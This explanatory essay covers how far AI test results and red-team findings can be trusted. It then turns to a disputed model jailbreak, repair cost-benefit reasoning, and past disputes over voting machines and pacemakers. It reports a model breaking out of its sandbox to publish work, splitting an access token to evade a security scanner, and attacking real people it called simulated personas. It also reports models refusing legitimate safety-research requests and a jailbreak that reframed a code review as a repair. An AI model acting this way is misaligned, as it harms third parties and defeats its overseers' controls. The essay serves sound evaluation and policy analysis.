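The re-examination badly weakened the claim that models want to survive, but it weakened much less the claim that they may disable a control that gets in the way of their work. An owner who blames ambiguous instructions has found a cause, but users write ambiguous instructions every day, and few will run 1,000 trials to find a wording that works. The Google DeepMind researchers accepted this and called the result evidence of accident risk rather than evidence that a model pursues its own agenda.

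### Measuring whether a test looks real

Researchers have since begun to measure how realistic tests are. One method is to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask it which is the test. If the model cannot tell, its behaviour in the test is less likely to be a reaction to being tested.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* while studying whether four models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. They began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and invents the results of every command the tested model runs. These invented results are often unconvincing, so the team studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and copied its tools and the way it manages information.

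For comparison, the team had logs of AISI's own staff using Claude Code for real work. It summarised the tasks in those logs and ran the same tasks through the simulation, so that the main difference between the two sets of transcripts was whether the surroundings were real. The most successful model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most models did worse than guessing. (A score far below 50% would have been bad news, because it would mean that the model could tell the two apart and had only mixed up the labels. The team describes the scores as near chance.)

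The simulation became easier to recognise once it contained an opportunity for sabotage. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a command that returns implausible output, from suspicion caused by the task. Better engineering can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, because models rarely work on their own retraining and a request to do so is itself a reason to suspect a test. If developers start giving models such tasks in real use, the same suspicion will arise there, and the same test will become more representative.

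Another method is to count how often a model remarks, unprompted, on being tested. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The count depends on which attempts are included, because the model running the simulation can rewind the conversation and try something else when the tested model refuses or remarks on the test. Counting only the final attempt misses suspicions that arose in abandoned ones, so the team counted both with and without the abandoned attempts.

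The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers judged every flagged run they checked to be a false alarm. However, the two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research, for instance when it would reduce a model's autonomy. Outside the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests from AISI staff for help with their actual work, one of which was to format descriptions of the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

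Another approach is to build the whole test from real usage. According to a summary in AI Brief (2026), OpenAI's Deployment Simulation used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how a new model may behave after launch. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the predicted rate of a behaviour is 10 in every 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would put the true rate at about 7 or 15. Predictions this accurate are good enough to decide which problems to work on first.

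Tests based on old conversations avoid contrived plots, but they are poor at finding rare events. If a model does something terrible once in ten million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of including a case. They also reflect what people asked of older models. Staged scenarios are designed to elicit rare events but don't show how rare they are, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

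### What a silent model may have noticed

A low rate of remarks about testing does not prove that a test is realistic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an evaluation. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack someone who was not part of the task. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as people intend, in only 2% of runs, but it gave that answer 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

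Neither number measures how often suspicion changed what the model did. The question may have prompted a thought that played no part while the model was working. A model can also react to a cue without writing about it, and outside testers cannot always see its reasoning. Souly and colleagues recorded no remarks about testing from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

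A fairer comparison would also ask the model after real work whether it was being tested. If it labels 45% of tests as tests but also 40% of real assignments, the tests are fairly realistic and the model is generally suspicious. Souly and colleagues compared simulated and real work on ordinary programming tasks and found similar rates. To learn whether suspicion affects behaviour, researchers would also have to add or remove the cues and see whether the behaviour changes, as it did when Anthropic added its notice to the blackmail scenario.

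The problem is most awkward for developers whose test results are favourable. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

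Developers rely on such assessments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Anthropic used one to conclude that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, though Anthropic was only "moderately confident" of this. A company that dismisses a failure in a staged test because the model knew it was being tested should discount good results for the same reason.

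### When the model calls real people simulated

Models also sometimes say they suspect a simulation when the situation is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to real people as "personas" in the exercise. OpenAI found that its models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, according to a system card that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer with many users should expect some agents to wrongly assume that their actions have no consequences.

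Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take to stop Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically write a summary of their progress and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed language describing people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer of the targeted software was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

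With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were also weak. The most common one, which appeared in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. All the bad arguments the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

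This complicates the finding that Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it stated that it was in a test. A model may behave well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but it may also treat attacks as permissible because it believes the targets are not real. Researchers who call both beliefs "awareness" could conclude that awareness makes models safer or more dangerous, depending on which belief they measured.

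The developers' objection is weaker if a model will also call real people simulated, because the same remark in a test then does not show that its behaviour would stop outside the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This advice is harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

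### Failures in OpenAI's internal use

Evidence from real work avoids most of these difficulties. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access after the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub, a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox meant to keep them off the internet blocked them. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other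 contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-breaking entries.

In another case, the model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it for using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

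These cases support the staged results on one point, that a model may defeat a restriction to finish its task. The GitHub case has the same structure as the shutdown experiment, in which two instructions conflict and the model follows the one that completes the job. Nobody had written a menacing plot, so it is hard to argue that the model was playing a villain. But neither case involves blackmail or self-preservation, and OpenAI does not report how many sessions went well, so there is no rate to compare with Anthropic's 96%. The cases are also not quite ordinary use, since OpenAI describes the contest work as an internal evaluation.

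The incidents also show that an unrealistic test can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's older tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, so they could miss misbehaviour that emerges only in longer sessions, such as finding a hole in the sandbox. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and reported that improvements on them carried over to real use, but gave no figures. It also replayed some of the situations with a new monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason.

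The blog thezvi welcomed the pause and the disclosure, but argued that a model is fundamentally misaligned if it circumvents its restrictions, against the user's obvious wishes, to complete a task. It argued that better memory for instructions treats only the symptoms. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and had trained the new one to do better. That training would help if the model forgot the rule about Slack, but forgetting would not explain the disguised token, because the model had just described the scanner it was evading.

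## Whether the attack adds to what is already possible

A system owner can also argue that an attack does no extra harm because attackers can get the same result elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when the US government objected to a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. The government was not persuaded, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers three days after launch.

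### Measuring what an attacker gains

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between two probabilities. Let *P* be an attacker's chance of success with the system in question, and *P*₀ the chance with the best other tools the attacker could get. The uplift is then

*P* − *P*₀

A successful test attack provides evidence only about how often the task can be done with the attack. Measuring what the attack adds also requires the success rate with existing tools. If a jailbroken model completes some task 90% of the time and a free scanner completes it 88% of the time, the jailbreak adds two percentage points. If the scanner completes it 5% of the time, the jailbreak adds 85 percentage points.

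*P*₀ depends on the attacker, since a novice may gain a lot from an answer that an expert could write unaided. It also depends on what the attacker can obtain, including rival models with weak safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For any attacker with $300 and the necessary skill, *P*₀ therefore reflects whatever those two models can do.

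The usual test is to run the same requests on weaker or rival systems and compare the outputs. In a fair comparison, each system gets the same material, number of attempts and human help, and the graders don't know which system produced which answer. The graders also have to count wrong answers, because if a model lists a hundred suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still has to do most of the work.

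A model can provide some uplift even if it scores the same as an existing one, because attackers can use both. If each model finds 20 flaws in a program but only 10 are found by both, an attacker with both models has 30.

### Launch and withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

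Researchers at Amazon found the bypass within days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as a repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

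Anthropic's account is less mild in that it describes one case where the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may well describe the same output, since a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should stop.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

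Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. It is unclear what they reported. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

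The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls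 on a particular frontier model.

HEAL Security reported that, around the same time, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by a different method. Anthropic's account of the directive concerns only the Amazon report, so his claim does not affect the comparison below.

### What the government said in its defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says that the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report was probably behind the order. Officials do not appear to have published a technical analysis since.

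The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Sacks said that both the government and the "trusted partner" who reported the jailbreak disagreed with Anthropic's view that it wasn't serious. He also pointed out that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, and found it hard to see how a jailbreak of it could be minor. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

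Sacks's argument is about how powerful the model behind the safeguards is, whereas uplift depends on how much of that power the bypass released. Suppose the hospital with the electronic painkiller cabinets also keeps paracetamol in one drawer, and the testers open that drawer. The head of pharmacy can reasonably say that anyone can buy paracetamol at a shop. Telling her that the cabinet also contains morphine would be a poor reply unless the same trick opens the morphine drawer.

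But a better argument for the officials' position is that if researchers can bypass one safeguard within days of a model's release, it is reasonable to worry about the others. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a minor failure in the safeguards of a very capable model is a warning, even if it has not yet allowed anything dangerous.

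Officials may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had already damaged its relations with security officials by giving more organisations access to Mythos. If that is right, showing that the jailbreak was harmless would have addressed only some of the officials' concerns.

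### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, unlike a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would therefore stop nearly all new releases. CNAS likewise considers all models fundamentally vulnerable.

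This is a good argument against a policy of recalling any model that has a narrow jailbreak. It is weaker against the official's more limited position, which would apply only to models at Mythos's level. Few models would have been at that level in June, though their number was bound to grow.

Anthropic's other objection, made on 12 June, was that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. On 30 June it said that many less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

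The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it ironic that Anthropic, after months of warning about its model's abilities, now had to argue that rivals could do the same. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic claimed only that the bypass had not reached the dangerous abilities. Still, its warnings implied that a mistake about this would be serious.

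### How much the comparison shows

Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its newest product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It named the models but did not publish the prompts, the outputs or how many attempts each model had. It said that every model could write the exploit but only that "many" could find the flaws, so some models may have missed some of the flaws.

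The flaws were also easy, if Anthropic's description is right, so models that all succeeded on them may still differ greatly in ability. Some of the flaws were publicly known, so any of the models might have seen them in training.

Even if the examples were harder, there would need to be many of them. If a jailbroken Fable 5 outperformed every rival on one program in ten, a comparison on five randomly chosen programs would show no difference 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

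The more important question is how a few matching outputs relate to a whole attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the automation of multi-stage intrusions as an example of how a model might meaningfully amplify threats. Imagine an intrusion with five steps, where finding a flaw is the first. Fable 5 and its best rival both complete that step 90% of the time, but Fable 5 completes each of the other four 80% of the time and the rival only 40%. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing the whole intrusion are

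Fable 5: 0.9 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 37%

Rival: 0.9 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 2%

A test of only the first step would find the two models equal, even though one is 16 times as likely to complete all five. That difference matters only if the jailbreak works on every step. If it unblocks only the first, the attacker has to use the rival model for the rest and still succeeds about 2% of the time. Anthropic's claim about uplift therefore depends on its claim that the jailbreak is narrow. Matching outputs on the one unblocked task are nearly enough to support the uplift claim if the jailbreak is narrow, but they show very little if it is broad.

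Anthropic said that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. Its post does not report an attempt to find out whether the technique could, for example by trying it on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. The company was unusually well placed to do so, because Mythos 5 shows what the same model does with fewer safeguards. Testers could give a set of hard tasks to Mythos 5, to the jailbroken Fable 5 and to the best rival. If their scores are *M*, *F* and *R*, the share of Mythos 5's advantage that the jailbreak releases is

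(*F* − *R*) / (*M* − *R*)

Suppose that out of 100 difficult flaws, Mythos 5 finds 60 and the rival finds 20, an advantage of 40. If a jailbroken Fable 5 finds 24, the jailbreak has released 10% of that advantage, which would support Anthropic. If it finds 56, the jailbreak has released 90%, which would support Sacks.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of Anthropic's comparison. Moussouris's review is the closest to an independent check, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she read the paper without repeating its experiments. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. According to her, Amazon's researchers had also tried their prompts on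 Mythos and on Opus, a weaker model, so their paper may already contain a partial comparison by someone other than Anthropic. She does not say in her post how the outputs differed.

The other outside checks concern the safeguards and do not show whether the Amazon technique gave attackers anything new. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the same Commerce Department that issued the directive, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI found in late July that Fable 5's safeguards held under conditions in which two rivals' failed. However, CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

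### Repairing a flaw while calling it minor

Talks in Washington had ended by 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It gave no figure for variants of the technique. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company did not say how much more often. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was right that trying would have a downside, though Anthropic could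 at least block the known technique.

It is less clear what attackers lose from the repair. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right about uplift, someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may now get much the same answer from a different model. The repair is valuable mainly if Anthropic was wrong, because it also stops people from using the technique on harder code, where Opus 4.8 would fail.

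Anthropic explains this with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made the margin especially wide for Fable 5. In its view, the Amazon technique got past the block on some requests in the margin but didn't produce anything dangerous. Similarly, the hospital locks up its paracetamol. A thief who steals only paracetamol has still beaten the lock, so the hospital has reason to repair it even though the loss is trivial.

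However, the boundary of the margin is debatable. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists repairing simple or known flaws as benign use, which it does not intend to block, and exploit development as high-risk use, which it does. Amazon's researchers got some of each, so Anthropic's description of the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a little generous.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before release. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws, and began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

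Anthropic never conceded that the jailbreak was serious, and the government lifted the controls without requiring it to. Repairing the flaw was much easier than agreeing on how serious it was, but the repair took longer than the original deadline allowed. A company can switch off a model within 90 minutes, but Anthropic needed until the end of June to train and test a classifier. Officials who want a company to repair a model rather than withdraw it have to allow time for the repair, perhaps with temporary limits on the model's use.

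### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed a common scale of severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Existing scores for software flaws and attack potential do not measure what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's other tools. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score four properties:

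- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires output at expert level, or a large gain in speed for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
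- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, unless capability gain is 0. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Raters may raise the provisional level, for instance if no quick repair exists or the jailbreak combines with another one, but they may not lower it.

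Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how an attack's severity depends on what is already possible. Log4Shell is a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring against current tools makes sense for a single finding, but it can miss how much risk builds up over a series of releases. If ten developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small gain over what already existed, although the ten releases together may have helped attackers a great deal.

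CNAS proposed a different set of four properties: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long agent task, a distinction directly relevant to the five-step intrusion. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Unlike a scale alone, this would have someone other than the developer make the comparison.

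By November 2026 the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum released the first version of its own framework that month to give developers a common method for rating attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a proposal modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. The framework therefore kept the main ideas of the June outline, but it was still an industry proposal that bound no government.

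### Two invented jailbreaks

Two invented cases show how Anthropic's draft works. In the first, a prompt posted on a public forum gets a model to point out flaws in beginners' programming exercises, which it would normally refuse to do. In the second, a specialist spends four months developing a method that gets the model to find previously unknown flaws in several kinds of server software, and she tells only the developer.

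| Property | Forum prompt | Specialist's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free scanners find the same flaws | 4, because no other tool finds these flaws |
| Breadth | Would be high, since it works on hundreds of exercises | Fairly high, since it works on several kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponisation | Would be high, since it works on the first try | Low, since it needs skilled prompting and many retries |
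| Discoverability | Would get full marks | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0 | The level for the total score, or higher at the raters' discretion |

The scale correctly rates the specialist's method as more worrying than the forum prompt, even though more people could use the prompt.

Raters could still disagree about both. One might give the forum prompt a 1 for capability gain because the model explains each flaw to a beginner in a way that a scanner does not. Scoring would then continue and the high scores for the other three properties would count, so a one-point disagreement about the first property can change the total by much more than one point.

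The specialist's method is hard to rate because its scores can change over time. Its discoverability is 0 only while it stays secret, and one leaked message could raise that score to the maximum overnight. A cautious rater might also expect another specialist to find the method within months. Its capability gain could fall just as quickly if rival models become able to find the same flaws, so any rating needs a date and a list of the tools the raters compared. Two raters who agree on every score may still choose different final levels, because the draft lets them raise a level at their discretion.

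The same difficulty would have arisen with the Amazon jailbreak. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak's capability gain was at or near 0, which would settle its rating as CJS-0. But Sacks evidently believed that it gave access to something no rival model offered. Using the scale, the two sides would have seen which score they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone to run the models on harder code.

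## What gets fixed, delayed or withdrawn after a dispute

Anthropic and the US government never agreed on how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, but Anthropic still withdrew the model, repaired its safeguards and rereleased it. People who disagree about whether a test was realistic may still agree on how to respond to the result. When they don't agree on a response, the outcome depends largely on who has the power to decide.

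### The break-even sum

Suppose that a repair costs *C*, that a successful attack would cause a loss *L*, and that the repair removes a share *r* of the risk. If *p* is the chance of a successful attack over the period that matters, the repair prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. The repair is worth making when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

If a repair costs $2 million and removes 80% of the risk of a $400 million loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2/320, or 0.625%.

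A dispute about the threat model affects the decision only when the owner's and testers' estimates of the chance of an attack fall on opposite sides of the threshold for repair, such as 0.1% and 5%. If the owner puts the chance at 1% and the testers put it at 20%, both estimates are above the threshold, so both sides should want the repair. If their estimates are 0.01% and 0.5%, both should leave the flaw alone.

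Repairs can also do damage. If the update has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 million breakdown, that adds $500,000 to its expected cost and raises the chance of an attack needed to justify it to about 0.78%. A cheap restriction may make sense when a full repair does not. If the owner can halve the risk by switching off the vulnerable function for $300,000, doing so is justified once the chance of an attack exceeds 0.15%. An owner who puts that chance at 0.3% should therefore restrict the system and not pay for the repair.

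The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If customers or the public would bear nine-tenths of the $400 million, the threshold is 6.25% for an owner that counts only its own share, but stays at 0.625% for a regulator that counts the whole loss. If both put the chance of an attack at 2%, the regulator would order a repair that the owner would refuse, even though they agree on how realistic the attack is.

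### California's voting machines

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state in January 2007, after making electronic voting a major theme of her campaign. State law let her review voting systems and withdraw approval from any she found defective or unacceptable. She hired the University of California to test systems from Diebold, Sequoia and Hart InterCivic. UC Santa Barbara, whose researchers attacked the Sequoia system, said the three companies together served 43 of the state's 58 counties and 9 million voters. According to electionline (2007), all three cooperated and provided everything the state requested.

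The red teams had to try to compromise the machines without assuming that compensating controls were in place. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, writes that the teams showed all three systems could be compromised under these conditions. They also found that some attacks on the Sequoia machines required no knowledge of the source code. Malicious software could spread from a single Diebold or Sequoia machine to the central computer and back.

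At a public hearing on 30 July, the vendors and county election officials criticised the review. *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review* (Harmon, 2007) reports that Sequoia called it an "unrealistic, worst-case scenario". A Sequoia sales executive said it proved only that people can successfully attack any computer if they are allowed to tamper with it outside its normal environment. Diebold pointed to states' procedures for storing and testing equipment. Stephen Weir, president of the county election officials' association, thought the review had more to do with headlines than with science.

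The testers themselves complained that five weeks was too short to understand the systems' flaws fully, and Bowen called the short testing time her greatest regret. They may have missed flaws for lack of time, but that was no reason to discount the ones they found.

Bowen could withdraw approval only for elections at least six months away, and California's presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. That gave her until 3 August 2007, a week after the test reports came out. Minutes before midnight on the last day, she withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with about 40 conditions.

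Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* describes the main conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, to provide one machine per polling place for disabled voters. Officials had to count every vote from those machines by hand. Hart's touchscreens, which the testers had found less vulnerable, and all three companies' paper-ballot scanners stayed in wider use with extra security and audits. Counties also had to reinstall the software, block unneeded ports, ban wireless connections, and follow rules on security seals and who handled the equipment.

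Officials had complained that the testers ignored their seals and storage procedures. Bowen's conditions answered this objection by making such procedures compulsory. She told Ainsworth (2007), in *Banning of voting machines stirs pot*, that you have to "assume that somebody is going to get in" and then work out what other layers of security there are.

Compulsory procedures may still fail, as tests of a fourth system showed. The vendor ES&S had delivered InkaVote Plus, which Los Angeles County used, too late for the main review. Bowen withdrew approval because the company had failed to cooperate, then had another group of experts test the system. According to the California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*, the testers removed the tamper-evident seals with household chemicals and tools and could replace them undetected. They also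 opened a lock with a common office item. In January 2008 Bowen approved the system only as Los Angeles used it, to warn voters about mistakes on their ballots but not to count votes.

### What the conditions cost

The restrictions on Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens affected 21 counties. Weir estimated that buying scanners and paper ballots in time for the primary could cost up to $66 million, or about $3 million per county. He also warned that anything more than minimal changes to the machines would require new federal approval, which could take up to eight months, by which time the primary would be over.

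San Diego County expected to avoid most of the expense because its purchase contract required Diebold to supply another voting system if the state withdrew approval. Bowen thought the counties could manage because about three-quarters of California's voters already used paper ballots.

Nobody knows what a wrongly decided election costs, but the break-even sum can be used to work out how large that loss would have to be to justify the conditions. If they cost $66 million and removed 80% of the risk, someone who put the chance of a successful attack at 1% would need to value an honest result at $8.25 billion or more, or $825 million at a 10% chance. County election officials questioned the chance of an attack, objecting that there was no evidence of a security breach, while Bowen mostly stressed the size of the loss, saying she had to prevent an election disaster.

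San Diego and three other counties sued over a related requirement. State law already made officials check the machines by hand-counting ballots from 1% of precincts, and Bowen had raised this to 10% for contests with a margin below 0.5%. In August 2008 the appeal court held that she had the authority to do so but had skipped the public notice and comment that state law required. Irion (2008), in *County of San Diego v. Bowen*, wrote that the requirements were therefore void, whether or not they were wise or necessary. The judges did not rule on whether the tests were realistic.

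Emergency regulations restored the larger hand count on 20 October, about two weeks before the presidential election. Santa Barbara County later claimed $250,126 for less than three weeks of this work and estimated the statewide cost at $817,480. Bowen had wanted the vendors to pay, and the dispute over who should pay lasted much longer than the one over the tests. In *Post Election Manual Tally (PEMT)* (2014), the California Commission on State Mandates decided unanimously that the state had to reimburse the counties.

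The vendors agreed to make changes without accepting the criticism. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* reports that Sequoia called the review "a helpful theoretical exercise" but maintained that the review's procedures were unrealistic. According to Yahoo! News, Sequoia still said it would make the necessary improvements, and Hart defended its equipment but promised to meet the requirements. The state was still revising its conditions for the Diebold system in December 2009. According to the California Secretary of State, the state withdrew approval from the last of that company's systems in August 2019.

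### St. Jude Medical's pacemakers

The dispute over St. Jude Medical's heart devices began with outsiders who stood to make money if the public believed them, whereas in California an official with legal power over the machines had ordered the tests. On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters said that hackers could attack the company's pacemakers and defibrillators, and that it had sold the company's shares short, betting that the price would fall. MedSec, the security company that did the research, had a financial arrangement with Muddy Waters, Fortune (2016) reported. Researchers usually tell the manufacturer first, but MedSec went to short sellers, according to the Star Tribune.

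The accusation came while St. Jude's $25 billion sale to Abbott Laboratories, agreed in April, was still pending. St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and several individuals on 7 September, alleging defamation, false advertising, conspiracy and manipulation of the share price. MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016) reported that the shares had fallen about 4% since the announcement.

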